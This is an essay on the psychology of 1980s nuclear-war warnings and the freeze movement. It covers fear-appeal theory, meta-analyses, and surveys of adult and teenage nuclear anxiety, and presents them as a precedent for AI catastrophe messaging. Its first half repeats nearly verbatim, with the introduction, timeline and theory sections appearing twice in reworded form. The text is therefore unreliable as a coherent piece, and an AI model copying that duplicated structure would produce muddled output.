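# Nuclear War Warnings and the 1980s Freeze Movement as a Precedent for AI Catastrophe Messaging

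## The nuclear threat of the early 1980s and what "efficacy" means

The nuclear freeze campaign was a mass movement in the United States in the first half of the 1980s. Its members wanted a bilateral freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would agree to a verifiable halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The campaign grew alongside warnings about nuclear war from physicians, scientists and writers, and from a television film that 100 million people watched in November 1983. Psychologists and pollsters studied how Americans responded to those warnings, leaving an unusually full record of how people react to news of a catastrophe that no household can prevent.

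That record now interests people who warn of AI catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI. Their audience can do very little about the danger on their own, whereas with climate change, the more familiar comparison, a household can at least cut its own emissions. Whether the nuclear case is the closer guide depends on how the warnings of the 1980s affected first the people who heard them and then governments.

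### From détente to the new missiles

Americans feared nuclear war well before 1980. In 1959, 64 percent named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16 percent, and soon afterwards war dropped off the list. The historian Paul Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, dates this decline from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which the public welcomed as the first step towards ending the nuclear danger. But the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and kept building weapons. The 1970s then brought détente, a period of easier relations in which the two governments signed their first limits on long-range missiles.

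Détente collapsed at the end of the 1970s, amid conflicts in Africa, Central America and Afghanistan. The Soviet Union was replacing its older missiles with the SS-20, a more accurate weapon that threatened Western Europe. NATO responded by planning to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles there. Ronald Reagan, who had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated, took office in 1981 and pursued a large weapons buildup.

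Officials' statements made matters worse. Reagan had publicly said that winning a nuclear war was feasible, according to *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023), a master's thesis on the media of 1983. The thesis takes this from a 1990 book by the astronomer Carl Sagan and a colleague, both critics of the president. Reagan also said the opposite, telling listeners in an April 1982 radio address that nobody could win a nuclear war. Other officials spoke of surviving one through shelter and evacuation, which physicians disputed.

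- June 1979: Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev sign SALT II, a treaty capping long-range nuclear weapons.
- December 1979: NATO decides to deploy cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe.
- December 1979: Soviet troops invade Afghanistan.
- January 1980: Carter asks the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II, which it never ratifies.
- April 1980: The arms analyst Randall Forsberg and several peace groups publish the freeze proposal.
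- November 1980: Reagan wins the presidency.
- March 1982: Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield bring a freeze resolution to Congress.
- June 1982: About a million people rally in New York against the arms race.
- Autumn 1982: Voters in nine of ten states with a freeze referendum approve it.
- March 1983: Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight.
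- May 1983: The House of Representatives passes a freeze resolution, 278 to 149.
- October 1983: Sagan introduces "nuclear winter" to the readers of *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement.
- November 1983: ABC broadcasts *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri.
- November 1983: The first Pershing II missiles reach West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walk out of the talks on them.
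- November 1984: Reagan wins re-election.
- March 1985: Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader.
- October 1986: Reagan and Gorbachev discuss abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik and part without a deal.
- December 1987: The two leaders sign the INF Treaty, which eliminates the SS-20, the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile.

### The two halves of a fear appeal

Psychologists already called what Sagan and the physicians were doing a "fear appeal", a message that describes a danger to get people to act against it. A fear appeal has two parts.

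One half is the threat, which has two parts. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and likelihood, which researchers usually call susceptibility, is the listener's own risk. A Dutch breast cancer campaign conveyed severity by saying that many women die of the disease, and susceptibility by saying that one woman in fourteen will develop it, followed by "You also run that risk!"

The other half is the remedy. Response efficacy is the belief that a recommended action would reduce the danger, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. A person can easily hold one belief without the other. For example, a smoker may be certain that quitting would save his life but equally certain that he cannot quit.

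The psychologist Ronald Rogers combined most of these ideas in 1975 in *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*. *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* (Maddux and Rogers, 1983) later added self-efficacy. In its experiment, 153 undergraduate smokers read made-up educational essays that gave differing accounts of how likely and how serious the harms of smoking were, how much quitting would help, and how able the reader was to quit. Describing the harms as more likely raised the students' stated intention to quit, as did describing quitting as more effective. The results also supported self-efficacy as a fourth component of the theory.

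*Protection motivation theory and health behaviour* (Balla and Hagger, 2024) describes two judgments a person makes about a threat. In the threat appraisal, she weighs severity and susceptibility against the benefits of carrying on as before. In the coping appraisal, she weighs response efficacy and self-efficacy against the drawbacks of acting. Together these produce "protection motivation", which is close to an ordinary intention and leads to action. Someone with a strong sense of threat may instead turn to distraction, denial or avoidance, which reduce distress without reducing the danger.

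How the two judgments combine matters a good deal for warnings about nuclear war. If they add, a terrifying threat still pushes people some way towards action when the remedy looks weak, but if they multiply, a remedy that looks useless cancels the threat's effect. Rogers originally specified an interaction, but Balla and Hagger find that most studies never test for one and that those that do have conflicting results. Few studies measure avoidance or denial.

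Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, gives more attention to people who respond to a threat by controlling their fear instead of the danger. It builds on Howard Leventhal's earlier idea that people facing a threat can try to control either one. *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences*, a study of warning labels on sweets, describes the order of events. A person first judges the threat. If it seems small, she ignores the message. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid, and only then does she judge the remedy.

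A person who perceives high threat and high efficacy moves into danger control. *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021) gives the example of someone who keeps her distance from others because she thinks COVID-19 is serious and personally relevant, and thinks social distancing is effective and easy. A person who perceives high threat but low efficacy moves into fear control, where she avoids the subject or turns against the message.

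In the model, people fail to act for two different reasons. The warning never frightened some of them, and it frightened others who saw no way out. The two groups look the same from the outside, and a campaigner who mistakes the second for the first will respond by making the message scarier.

### What the pooled experiments show

Researchers have tested this prediction many times, mostly on health topics. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, pooled the experiments available at the time and found, as the model implies, that strong fear changed behavior most when paired with a high-efficacy message and produced the most defensiveness when paired with a low-efficacy one. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, used much stricter criteria and included only the six studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured actual behavior.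 In those six, threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high.

A larger analysis points to a milder conclusion. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 people and found an average effect of d = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behavior. (The statistic d is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. At 0.29, the average person who saw the frightening message scores higher than roughly 61 percent of those who did not.) The average effect was 0.43 for messages with an efficacy statement and 0.21, still positive, for messages without one. The analysis found no condition under which fear appeals reliably backfired, and no difference between high and moderate levels of fear in the 21 samples that allowed the comparison. The studies varied widely, though. In one experiment, a message without an efficacy statement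 had almost no effect (d = -0.01), while the version with one had an effect of 0.81.

Tannenbaum and colleagues counted any kind of efficacy statement. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated information that the recommended action works from information that the listener is capable of it, across 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, looking only at intentions and behavior. Fear appeals had a larger effect when they included information that the action works (0.35) than when they didn't (0.18). Information that the listener is capable of the action made no clear difference (0.29 with it, 0.31 without), but this result is less certain because only one of the 84 manuscripts had varied self-efficacy information on its own. Bigsby and Albarracín advise always telling people that the recommended action works.

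Fear can work without an efficacy statement. If Peters and colleagues are right that it needs high efficacy, I think the most likely explanation is what the audience already believes.

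## The nuclear threat of the early 1980s and what "efficacy" means

The nuclear freeze campaign was a mass movement in the United States in the first half of the 1980s. Its members wanted Washington and Moscow to agree on a bilateral freeze, a verifiable halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The campaign grew alongside a wave of warnings about nuclear war from physicians, scientists and writers, and from a television film that 100 million people watched in November 1983. Psychologists and pollsters studied how Americans reacted to those warnings, and their work is an unusually full record of how people respond to news of a catastrophe that no household can prevent.

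That record is relevant to how to warn the public about AI catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control from advanced AI. As with nuclear war, people can do very little in private about the danger. Climate change, the more familiar comparison, differs in that households can at least cut their own emissions. Whether the nuclear case is the better guide depends on how the warnings of the 1980s affected first the people who heard them and then governments.

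### From détente to the new missiles

Americans had feared nuclear war before the 1980s. In 1959, 64 percent of them named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16 percent, and soon afterwards war dropped off the list. The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) dates the decline from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The public welcomed the treaty as a first step towards ending the nuclear danger, but the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and kept building weapons. The 1970s brought détente, a period of easier relations in which the two governments signed their first limits on long-range missiles.

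Détente collapsed at the end of the 1970s, amid conflicts in Africa, Central America and Afghanistan. The Soviet Union was replacing its older missiles with the SS-20, a more accurate weapon that threatened Western Europe. NATO responded by planning to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles there. Ronald Reagan, who had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated, took office in 1981 and began a large weapons buildup.

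Officials' statements added to the alarm. According to *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023), a master's thesis on the media of 1983, Reagan had publicly said that a nuclear war could be won. Powell takes this from a 1990 book by the astronomer Carl Sagan, a critic of Reagan's arms policy, and a colleague. But in a radio address in April 1982, Reagan told listeners that nobody could win such a war. Other officials spoke of surviving one through shelter and evacuation, which physicians disputed.

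- June 1979: Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev sign SALT II, a treaty capping long-range nuclear weapons.
- December 1979: NATO decides to deploy cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe.
- December 1979: Soviet troops invade Afghanistan.
- January 1980: Carter asks the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II, which it never ratifies.
- April 1980: The arms analyst Randall Forsberg and several peace groups publish the freeze proposal.
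- November 1980: Reagan wins the presidency.
- March 1982: Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield bring a freeze resolution to Congress.
- June 1982: About a million people rally in New York against the arms race.
- Autumn 1982: Voters in nine of the ten states with a freeze referendum approve it.
- March 1983: Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight.
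- May 1983: The House of Representatives passes a freeze resolution, 278 to 149.
- October 1983: Sagan introduces "nuclear winter" to the readers of *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement.
- November 1983: ABC broadcasts *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri.
- November 1983: The first Pershing II missiles reach West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walk out of the talks on them.
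- November 1984: Reagan wins re-election.
- March 1985: Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader.
- October 1986: Reagan and Gorbachev discuss abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik and part without a deal.
- December 1987: The two leaders sign the INF Treaty, which eliminates the SS-20, the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile.

### The two halves of a fear appeal

Sagan and the physicians were making what psychologists already called fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to get people to act against it. A fear appeal has two parts.

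One half is the threat, which consists of severity (how bad the harm would be) and the listener's own likelihood of harm, which researchers usually call susceptibility. In a breast cancer message from a 1984 study, the statement that many women die of the disease is about severity. The statement that one woman in fourteen will develop it, followed by "You also run that risk!", is about susceptibility.

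The other half is the remedy. Response efficacy is the belief that a recommended action would reduce the danger, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. A person can easily hold one belief without the other, as when a smoker is certain that quitting would save his life but equally certain that he cannot quit.

The psychologist Ronald Rogers combined most of these elements in 1975 in *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*. *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* (Maddux and Rogers, 1983) later tested the addition of self-efficacy. In the experiment, 153 undergraduate smokers received made-up educational essays that differed in how probable and how serious they said the harms of smoking were, how much they said quitting would help, and how able they said the reader was to quit. Students stated a stronger intention to stop when the essays described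 the harms as more probable or quitting as more effective. The results also supported self-efficacy as a fourth component.

*Protection motivation theory and health behaviour* (Balla and Hagger, 2024) describes two judgments a person makes about a threat. In the threat appraisal, she weighs its severity and her susceptibility to it against the benefits of carrying on as before. In the coping appraisal, she weighs response efficacy and self-efficacy against the drawbacks of acting. Together these produce "protection motivation", which is close to an ordinary intention and leads her to act. Someone with a strong sense of threat may instead turn to distraction, denial or avoidance, which reduce the distress but not the danger.

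For nuclear war, it matters whether the two judgments add or multiply. If they add, a terrifying threat still pushes people some way towards action even when the remedy looks weak. If they multiply, a remedy that looks useless leaves people with no motivation to act, however terrifying the threat. Rogers originally specified an interaction, but Balla and Hagger find that most studies never test for one, and that those that do have mixed results. Few studies measure avoidance or denial.

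Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, builds on Howard Leventhal's earlier idea that people who face a threat may try to control either the danger or their own fear. The second response is central to Witte's model. *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences*, a study of warning labels on sweets, describes the order of events. A person first judges the threat. If it seems small, she ignores the message. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid, and only then does she judge the remedy.

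Someone who perceives both high threat and high efficacy moves into danger control. *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021) gives the example of a person who keeps her distance because she thinks COVID-19 is serious and personally relevant, and thinks social distancing is effective and easy. Someone who perceives high threat but low efficacy moves into fear control, and avoids the subject or turns against the message.

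In this model, people may do nothing either because the warning never frightened them or because it frightened them and they saw no way out. The two groups look the same from the outside, and a campaigner who mistakes frightened people for unconcerned ones will make the message scarier.

### What the pooled experiments show

Researchers have tested the prediction many times, mostly on health topics. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) pooled the experiments available at the time and found, as the model implies, that strong fear changed behavior most when paired with a high-efficacy message and produced the most defensiveness when paired with a low-efficacy one. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used much stricter criteria, including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people actually did. In the six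 studies that qualified, threat had an effect only when efficacy was high.

A larger analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), points to a milder conclusion. It combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 people and found that fear appeals had an average effect of d = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behavior. (The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. At 0.29, the average person who saw the frightening message scores higher than roughly 61 percent of those who did not.) Messages with an efficacy statement had an effect of 0.43. Those without one still had a positive effect, at 0.21, and the analysis found no condition under which fear appeals reliably backfired. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, it found no difference between high and moderate levels of fear.

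Tannenbaum and colleagues counted any efficacy statement, whether it was about the recommended action working (response efficacy) or the listener being able to do it (self-efficacy). Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two across 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, looking only at intentions and behavior. The effect of fear appeals was clearly larger with response-efficacy information (0.35) than without it (0.18). Self-efficacy information made no clear difference (0.29 with it, 0.31 without), but this result is less certain because only one of the 84 manuscripts varied self-efficacy information on its own. Bigsby and Albarracín advise always telling people that the recommended action works.

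Peters and colleagues concluded that fear needs high efficacy, yet messages with no efficacy statement still have some effect, probably because people rely on what they already believe. Smokers, for example, already know that quitting is good for their lungs. Readers of nuclear warnings in 1982 had no such belief about what would prevent a war, so the figure of 0.21 is probably too high for them. There is some evidence against this view. In 17 comparisons the message actively cast doubt on the remedy, and Bigsby and Albarracín still found no backfire, though they treat that result with caution because so few studies have tested it.

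The bigger worry is that these findings may not apply outside health. Four-fifths of the messages Bigsby and Albarracín analyzed were about health, and about half of the samples were of college age. In their 11 comparisons on environmental and social problems, the category nearest to nuclear war, the effect was only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues got 0.24 for a similar category, but they also counted attitudes, which are easier to change. Even within health, evidence on behavior can be limited. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 studies, found favorable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

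*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* tested the theory in an experiment that compared how a frightening message, an efficacy-building message and a plainly informative one affected political activism on nuclear arms. Men who got the frightening message were less likely to act than men who got either of the others, while women who got it were more likely to act. These results don't fit any simple rule, and a single experiment cannot settle the question.

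### Self-, collective and political efficacy

Health researchers usually need only the terms self-efficacy and response efficacy, because the person who acts is the person who benefits. Discussing efficacy against nuclear war requires two more terms.

A box beside Sagan's article in *Parade*, headed "SOMETHING YOU CAN DO", asked readers to write two letters, one to Reagan and one to the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov. The magazine promised to deliver them. Almost anyone can write a letter, so self-efficacy was high. Response efficacy depends on whether the letters would make a nuclear war less likely, and Powell points to the mismatch between the size of the problem and the size of the proposed solution.

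Collective efficacy is the belief that people acting together can achieve their goal. The volunteers who got a freeze resolution onto the ballot in 62 western Massachusetts towns in 1980 needed a strong sense of it, because none of them could have carried a town alone. The resolution passed in 59 of the towns.

Political efficacy is the belief that citizens can influence what government does. The psychologist Susan Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that antinuclear activists held this belief strongly. They thought that citizens working together could get their government to reduce the chance of war. Political efficacy overlaps with collective efficacy, but a person can have either without the other. For example, a Massachusetts volunteer might have been sure that her group would win the town vote and equally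 sure that the federal government would ignore it.

### A danger that only governments can reduce

In most fear-appeal experiments the remedy is private, such as quitting smoking, using a condom or getting a vaccine. The private remedies for nuclear war were all ways to survive it, and a small number of Americans did build shelters and store food. Fiske calls them survivalists, and they believed that nuclear war could be survived but not prevented. Sagan rejected their remedies in his article, telling readers that neither a home shelter nor a flight to New Zealand would let them escape the cold, the dark and the radiation.

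A reader who accepted this could protect herself only by making war less likely, and the weapons belonged to two governments, one of which no American could vote out. She could write letters, vote, march or donate, but these actions worked only by influencing officials, so their response efficacy depended on other people's decisions. Enough citizens had to join in, the president or Congress had to give way, Moscow had to agree, and the agreement had to make war less likely. Someone who gave each of those four steps an even chance would put the whole campaign's chance of success at one in sixteen, and her own letter was a tiny part of that campaign.

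Avoidance also does less harm to the individual here than it does in health. Smokers who refuse to think about lung cancer run a higher risk of dying of it, but a citizen who refused to think about nuclear war in 1983 faced almost exactly the same odds as a neighbor who marched. Protection motivation theory classes avoidance as maladaptive because it keeps people from protecting themselves, but that label hardly fits an individual citizen, who gave up almost no protection by avoiding the subject. Sandman and Valenti (1986), in *Scared stiff*, an article for antinuclear activists, argued that frightening people further had only numbed many of them.

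## How much people feared nuclear war

In their complaint, Sandman and Valenti assume that the public was already frightened. Whether it was depends on the question asked. Most American adults in the early 1980s thought there was a fair chance of nuclear war and expected to die if it came, but few spent much time worrying about it. Teenagers reported much more worry, and psychiatrists and magazine writers argued for several years about whether to believe them.

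### What adults believed and felt

Fiske found that adults' answers about nuclear war had changed little since 1945 and varied surprisingly little by age, sex, race, education, income and politics. On average, people thought a nuclear war fairly unlikely in the next ten years. In a 1983 Gallup poll about a quarter called it very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely, and the rest either called it very likely or had no opinion. Asked for the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes, people in Pittsburgh gave an average of one in three and people in Chicago one in two.

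These averages are rough, because each comes from a single city and someone who answers "one in two" may only mean that they have no idea. They are also no higher than estimates from a generation earlier. In a 1954 study, the average person put the chance of another world war at fifty-fifty, and people overwhelmingly assumed that such a war would be nuclear.

People had become more pessimistic about their own chances of surviving a nuclear war. About 40 percent rated their chances as poor in the 1950s, and about 70 percent did by 1983. In the early 1950s, people still talked to interviewers about life after an atomic attack, with its panic, food shortages and broken transport, and 68 percent thought the military would either protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage. By the 1980s that confidence had gone. Fiske thinks this was probably because people believed that the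 Soviet Union was ahead in the arms race and that nobody could keep a nuclear war limited.

Most people who read Sagan on nuclear winter in *Parade* in October 1983 probably already expected to die in a nuclear war. A fear appeal could therefore teach them little about the severity of the threat.

People had a vague picture of nuclear war. Fiske and her colleagues asked people in a telephone survey to describe what came to mind, and their answers contained about twice as much abstract content ("Nobody left") as concrete content, such as burning buildings or screaming. They also described ruined property more than dead or injured people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talk almost entirely about human misery. A telephone survey may not draw out people's most vivid thoughts. Some therapists did report patients with detailed visions of nuclear holocaust, but patients who seek out a therapist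 known for peace activism are hardly typical.

When interviewers asked directly how nuclear war made them feel, people reported fear, terror, worry or sadness, but most seldom thought about it otherwise. Fiske points out that this is odd, because people who saw a one-in-three chance of war and no real chance of surviving it were in effect giving themselves a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. A cancer diagnosis with those odds would upset almost anyone. Psychologists offered several explanations, including "psychic numbing", the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's term for shutting off feeling about a threat too terrible to face.

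The averages also obscure the quite different conclusions people reached when they thought about nuclear war. Researchers at Colorado State University sorted people by outlook. "Romanticists" trusted human goodness to prevent a war and reported little anxiety. "Hedonists" thought war quite probable, took this as a reason to enjoy themselves now, and worried only moderately. "Altruistic fatalists" thought war quite possible and impossible to prevent, but also reported little anxiety. "Disarmists" thought and worried about it most. A poll that asked only about worry would have grouped romanticists, who expected no war, with altruistic fatalists, who saw no way to stop one.

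People agreed far more on policy. About 77 percent favored a mutual freeze, with few differences by sex, age, income or education, though the typical person opposed a freeze by the United States alone. Such broad support is still weak evidence of fear, because saying yes to a pollster takes little effort and a person can favor a freeze because it sounds sensible, without worrying much about nuclear war.

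### What children told researchers

Psychologists began asking children about nuclear war in the early 1960s. Escalona (1964), *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat*, describes one of the more careful studies, which used questions that didn't mention war. In it, 311 children aged 10 to 17 in and around New York City wrote answers to questions such as how the world might be different in about ten years, how they would like it to be different, and what they would ask for if given three wishes. They wrote about robots, trips to the moon and cures for fatal diseases, and one child's whole forecast for the decade was "We be dead." Of the 311 children, 218 (70 percent) brought up war or peace.

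The 70 percent includes everyone who mentioned war or peace, not only those who were afraid, although Escalona says that all but a few went beyond a pious wish for world peace. She gathered some of the answers in October and November 1962, around the time of the Cuban missile crisis. She called the work a set of pilot studies that presented no conclusions, but she was already convinced that uncertainty about mankind's future was having a "corrosive and malignant influence" on children's development.

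In the 1960s, the psychologist Milton Schwebel wrote about students' opinions on nuclear war. Researchers then did little work on the subject until the end of the 1970s. Schwebel returned to it in 1982, arguing that the threat made children more tense and anxious and that they coped through denial and false hope.

By then a task force of the American Psychiatric Association had published the study that set off the new wave. The psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack gave questionnaires to three samples of students, 1,143 in all and mostly adolescents, in 1978, 1979 and 1980. The 1978 questionnaire asked for short essays on questions like "What does the word nuclear bring to mind?" and "What effects has the threat of nuclear war had on you?" Most students were concerned about some aspect of the threat, some were afraid, and very few had taken any political position.

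The questionnaire's wording was a problem. "Nuclear" covers power stations as well as bombs, and one student's answer to the opening question began with clouds, pipes and smokestacks. The question about effects was also worded as if there were some. Beardslee (1986) later called the results preliminary in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*. He and Mack had not sampled systematically, the students could tell what the investigators were interested in, and the questionnaire did not allow comparison with other worries.

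The best sample came from Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan survey of high school seniors. Each spring from 1976 to 1982, it surveyed between 16,662 and 18,924 students at about 130 schools. It asked how often they worried about several national problems, including the chance of nuclear war. The share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7.2 percent in 1976 to 31.2 percent in 1982, while the share who never did fell from 19.9 to 4.6 percent. Girls' answers shifted about as sharply. The survey also asked whether students agreed that "nuclear or biological annihilation" would "probably be the fate of all mankind within my lifetime". Agreement rose from 23.1 to 35.3 percent among boys and from 20.2 to 36.0 percent among girls. But in 1982 a majority of seniors also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

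Other researchers asked in other ways, and the figures moved accordingly. Beardslee's review covers most of them.

| Survey | Young people | What researchers asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer and colleagues, 1983–84 | 356 high school juniors, Chicago area | What problems face the world (open question) | About 20% raised nuclear war or nuclear energy |
| Sommers and colleagues, 1984 | Over 1,000 students, Toronto | Three greatest worries (open question) | 51% named war and peace |
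| Solantaus and colleagues, early 1980s | 6,851 aged 12 to 18, Finland | Three main fears (open question in a health survey) | 81% named war |
| Goldenring and Doctor, 1983 | 913 aged 11 to 19, California | How much they worried about each of 20 things | 58% worried or very worried about nuclear war |
| Gallup, 1984 | 514 aged 13 to 18, United States | How likely a nuclear war was in their lifetimes | 51% somewhat likely, 15% very likely |

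The lowest and highest figures both come from open questions. We would expect open questions to give lower figures if a printed list prompts people to name fears they wouldn't otherwise mention, but the highest figure came from Finns filling in a form about their health habits. Part of the gap is probably because a student who can name three fears is more likely to mention war than one who answers a general question about the world's problems. The Finns who answered "war" also may not have meant nuclear war.

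People can worry about nuclear war, and even rank it high among their worries, without thinking about it often. In Toronto 10 percent of the students said they thought about nuclear war every day, and 8 percent said they felt fear or anxiety about it almost every day. Those are small minorities, though 8 percent of a school of 1,000 would still be 80 frightened teenagers. *Children in fear of nuclear war*, by Sommers, Goldberg and colleagues, found that preoccupation with nuclear war became less common with age while worry about unemployment grew.

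In *Children's and Adolescents' Response to the Prospect of Nuclear War*, Skeen and Paguio found many studies of adolescents but few of young children.

### The case against the studies

The psychologist Joseph Adelson and the education scholar Chester Finn made the harshest attack on the studies. According to Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education*, they argued that amateurs in survey research had done most of them, and that even the rest combined shoddy methods with an overt political purpose. The article also warned that psychiatrists who rushed to treat children's terror of nuclear weapons might be producing it, because adults pass fear to children very easily.

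The critics had a point that amateurs ran some of the surveys and that some of the research had political ties. The Harvard Crimson (1984) reported that a senior at Newton North High School had collected questionnaires from 950 schoolmates, and that a city physician in Akron, Ohio, had handed them out to more than 700 students. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War published a volume that included several of the foreign studies and an early version of Goldenring and Doctor's. Roberta Snow, who led the Educators for Social Responsibility program in Boston, worked with Mack and Beardslee on an interview study of 31 Boston-area adolescents, all of whom said that nuclear weapons impinged on their lives daily. Compared with the 10 percent in Toronto who thought about nuclear war every day, this looks like a result that the interviews helped produce.

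Crisis Magazine's *The Children Against Nukes* argued that the freeze campaign had used fear of a nuclear holocaust as a basic organizing tool and had frightened impressionable children more than adults. It cited survey figures in which 24 percent of young people had dreamed about nuclear war, compared with 12 percent of adults.

Robert Coles was a harder critic to dismiss, because he was a child psychiatrist who had spent his career listening to children. In *The Moral Lives of Children* (1985), he concluded from repeated interviews with the same children that the deeply concerned ones were largely, if not entirely, upper-class, with parents in the antinuclear movement. He thought lower-class children had other worries, and that some children who professed concern might be pretending.

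Beardslee replied that Coles had not said how he chose the children he interviewed, how many there were, or how he decided which ones to write about. Beardslee also thought the Michigan data ruled out a class explanation. In 1982, seniors who did not plan to go to college were consistently more pessimistic than those who did. That year, 46 percent of black seniors expected nuclear or biological annihilation in their lifetimes, compared with 34 percent of white seniors.

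This only partly answers Coles, who was talking about what occupied children's minds. A student who never otherwise thinks about nuclear war can easily agree with a gloomy statement on a form. The unprompted answers Escalona collected from children in the 1960s are more direct evidence, and they tend to support him. War came up in the answers of 39 percent of her poorest children (leaving out one very pessimistic group from Harlem), 62 percent of the lower-middle-class ones, 77 percent of the middle-middle-class ones and 100 percent of the upper-middle-class ones, most of them at private schools. She thought that poverty, gangs and school grades left the poor children less "room" for remote dangers. But when they did mention war, they were at least as pessimistic as the rest, and the Toronto students who reported daily fear were, on the whole, poorer than their classmates.

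The charge of leading questions is justified for the task force study but weak for the Michigan surveys. Jerald Bachman, who reported the Michigan figures, was studying young people's attitudes toward the military and the draft, and his respondents rated nuclear war as one of several national problems. More importantly, a biased question should be about as biased in 1976 as in 1982, so bias can't explain why four times as many boys reported frequent worry by the end of that period. The freeze campaign doesn't explain much of the rise either, because the increase was steady and the freeze proposal only appeared in April 1980. Détente was collapsing in those same years, and teenagers watched the news. Goldenring and Doctor's students named television, school and newspapers as their chief sources on nuclear war, and 51 percent said they had never discussed it with their parents.

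The critics had a stronger case on the question of harm. According to Commentary, Mack held that the arms race had a "significantly adverse impact" on young people's emotional lives. Beardslee, his co-author, conceded that no study had shown that the threat caused serious psychological illness, or had even tried to on a large scale. The available evidence was mixed. Fiske cites work that linked nuclear anxiety to drug use, low self-esteem and feeling little social support. Goldenring and Doctor found that their most worried students scored better than the others on self-esteem and adjustment, and had more hope that people could prevent a war. These correlations don't show whether the worry came before or after the traits linked to it.

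Fiske wanted to keep nuclear war in the public eye, but she warned her colleagues about false consensus, the tendency to assume that other people share one's own attitudes. Researchers worried enough about nuclear war to study it could easily overestimate how much it disturbed everyone else.

### Turning fear into a score

Later researchers tried to do better than single questions by building scales for nuclear anxiety, meaning reported worry, fear or despair about nuclear war. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, collected the instruments that researchers had validated, which means checked for whether they measure what they claim to. Typical items look like this:

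- A question about likelihood: "What is the probability of a full-scale nuclear war within 10 years?" People answer on a scale from 0 (no chance) to 10.
- Goldenring and Doctor's worry item, which is simply the words "nuclear war" in a long list of other worries. People mark each one from "not at all worried" to "very worried".
- A question about bodily reactions, in which people say how often talk of the destruction a bomb could cause "gives me a knot in my stomach", from never to always.
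- A question about attention, on how much time people spend thinking, talking, reading or watching programs about the threat.

A person can score high on any one of these and low on the rest, as the adult surveys suggest most Americans did. Answers to a single question about worry are therefore weak evidence of how often people think about nuclear war.

Some scales also mix feelings with political opinions. A 1991 scale by Chandler divides nuclear anxiety into despair, urgency and denial. Despair, meaning hopelessness about the future, is a feeling, but the urgency items cover opinions such as whether governments should forbid building nuclear weapons. A calm supporter of disarmament would presumably score higher on them than a supporter of Reagan's buildup who had nightmares about Soviet missiles. The denial items measure very optimistic views of the human ability to cope with nuclear weapons,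 so someone who became hopeful after weighing the evidence counts as being in denial.

Psychic numbing is even harder to measure, because the theory concerns people who report no feeling. One pair of researchers asked people whether they regarded nuclear war as a critical issue, whether they tried to learn about it, and whether they discussed their feelings or blocked them. These questions can identify people who know they are avoiding the subject, but they can't distinguish someone who has buried their fear from someone who has none, which was what Lifton's supporters and skeptics disagreed about. Other studies gave people a general anxiety test after getting them to think about nuclear war, which measures how upsetting the topic is once a psychologist has raised it.

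### How far to trust the findings

Kause and colleagues, including Fiske, screened 18,505 records from two databases, looking for every peer-reviewed English-language study of people's responses to nuclear weapons published from 1987 to January 2024. They found 256 articles. Only 57 (22 percent) used samples representative of the general population, while 70 relied on students and 65 on adults who happened to be available. Eight used a validated scale to measure feelings. Just four were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to go looking for a result afterwards.

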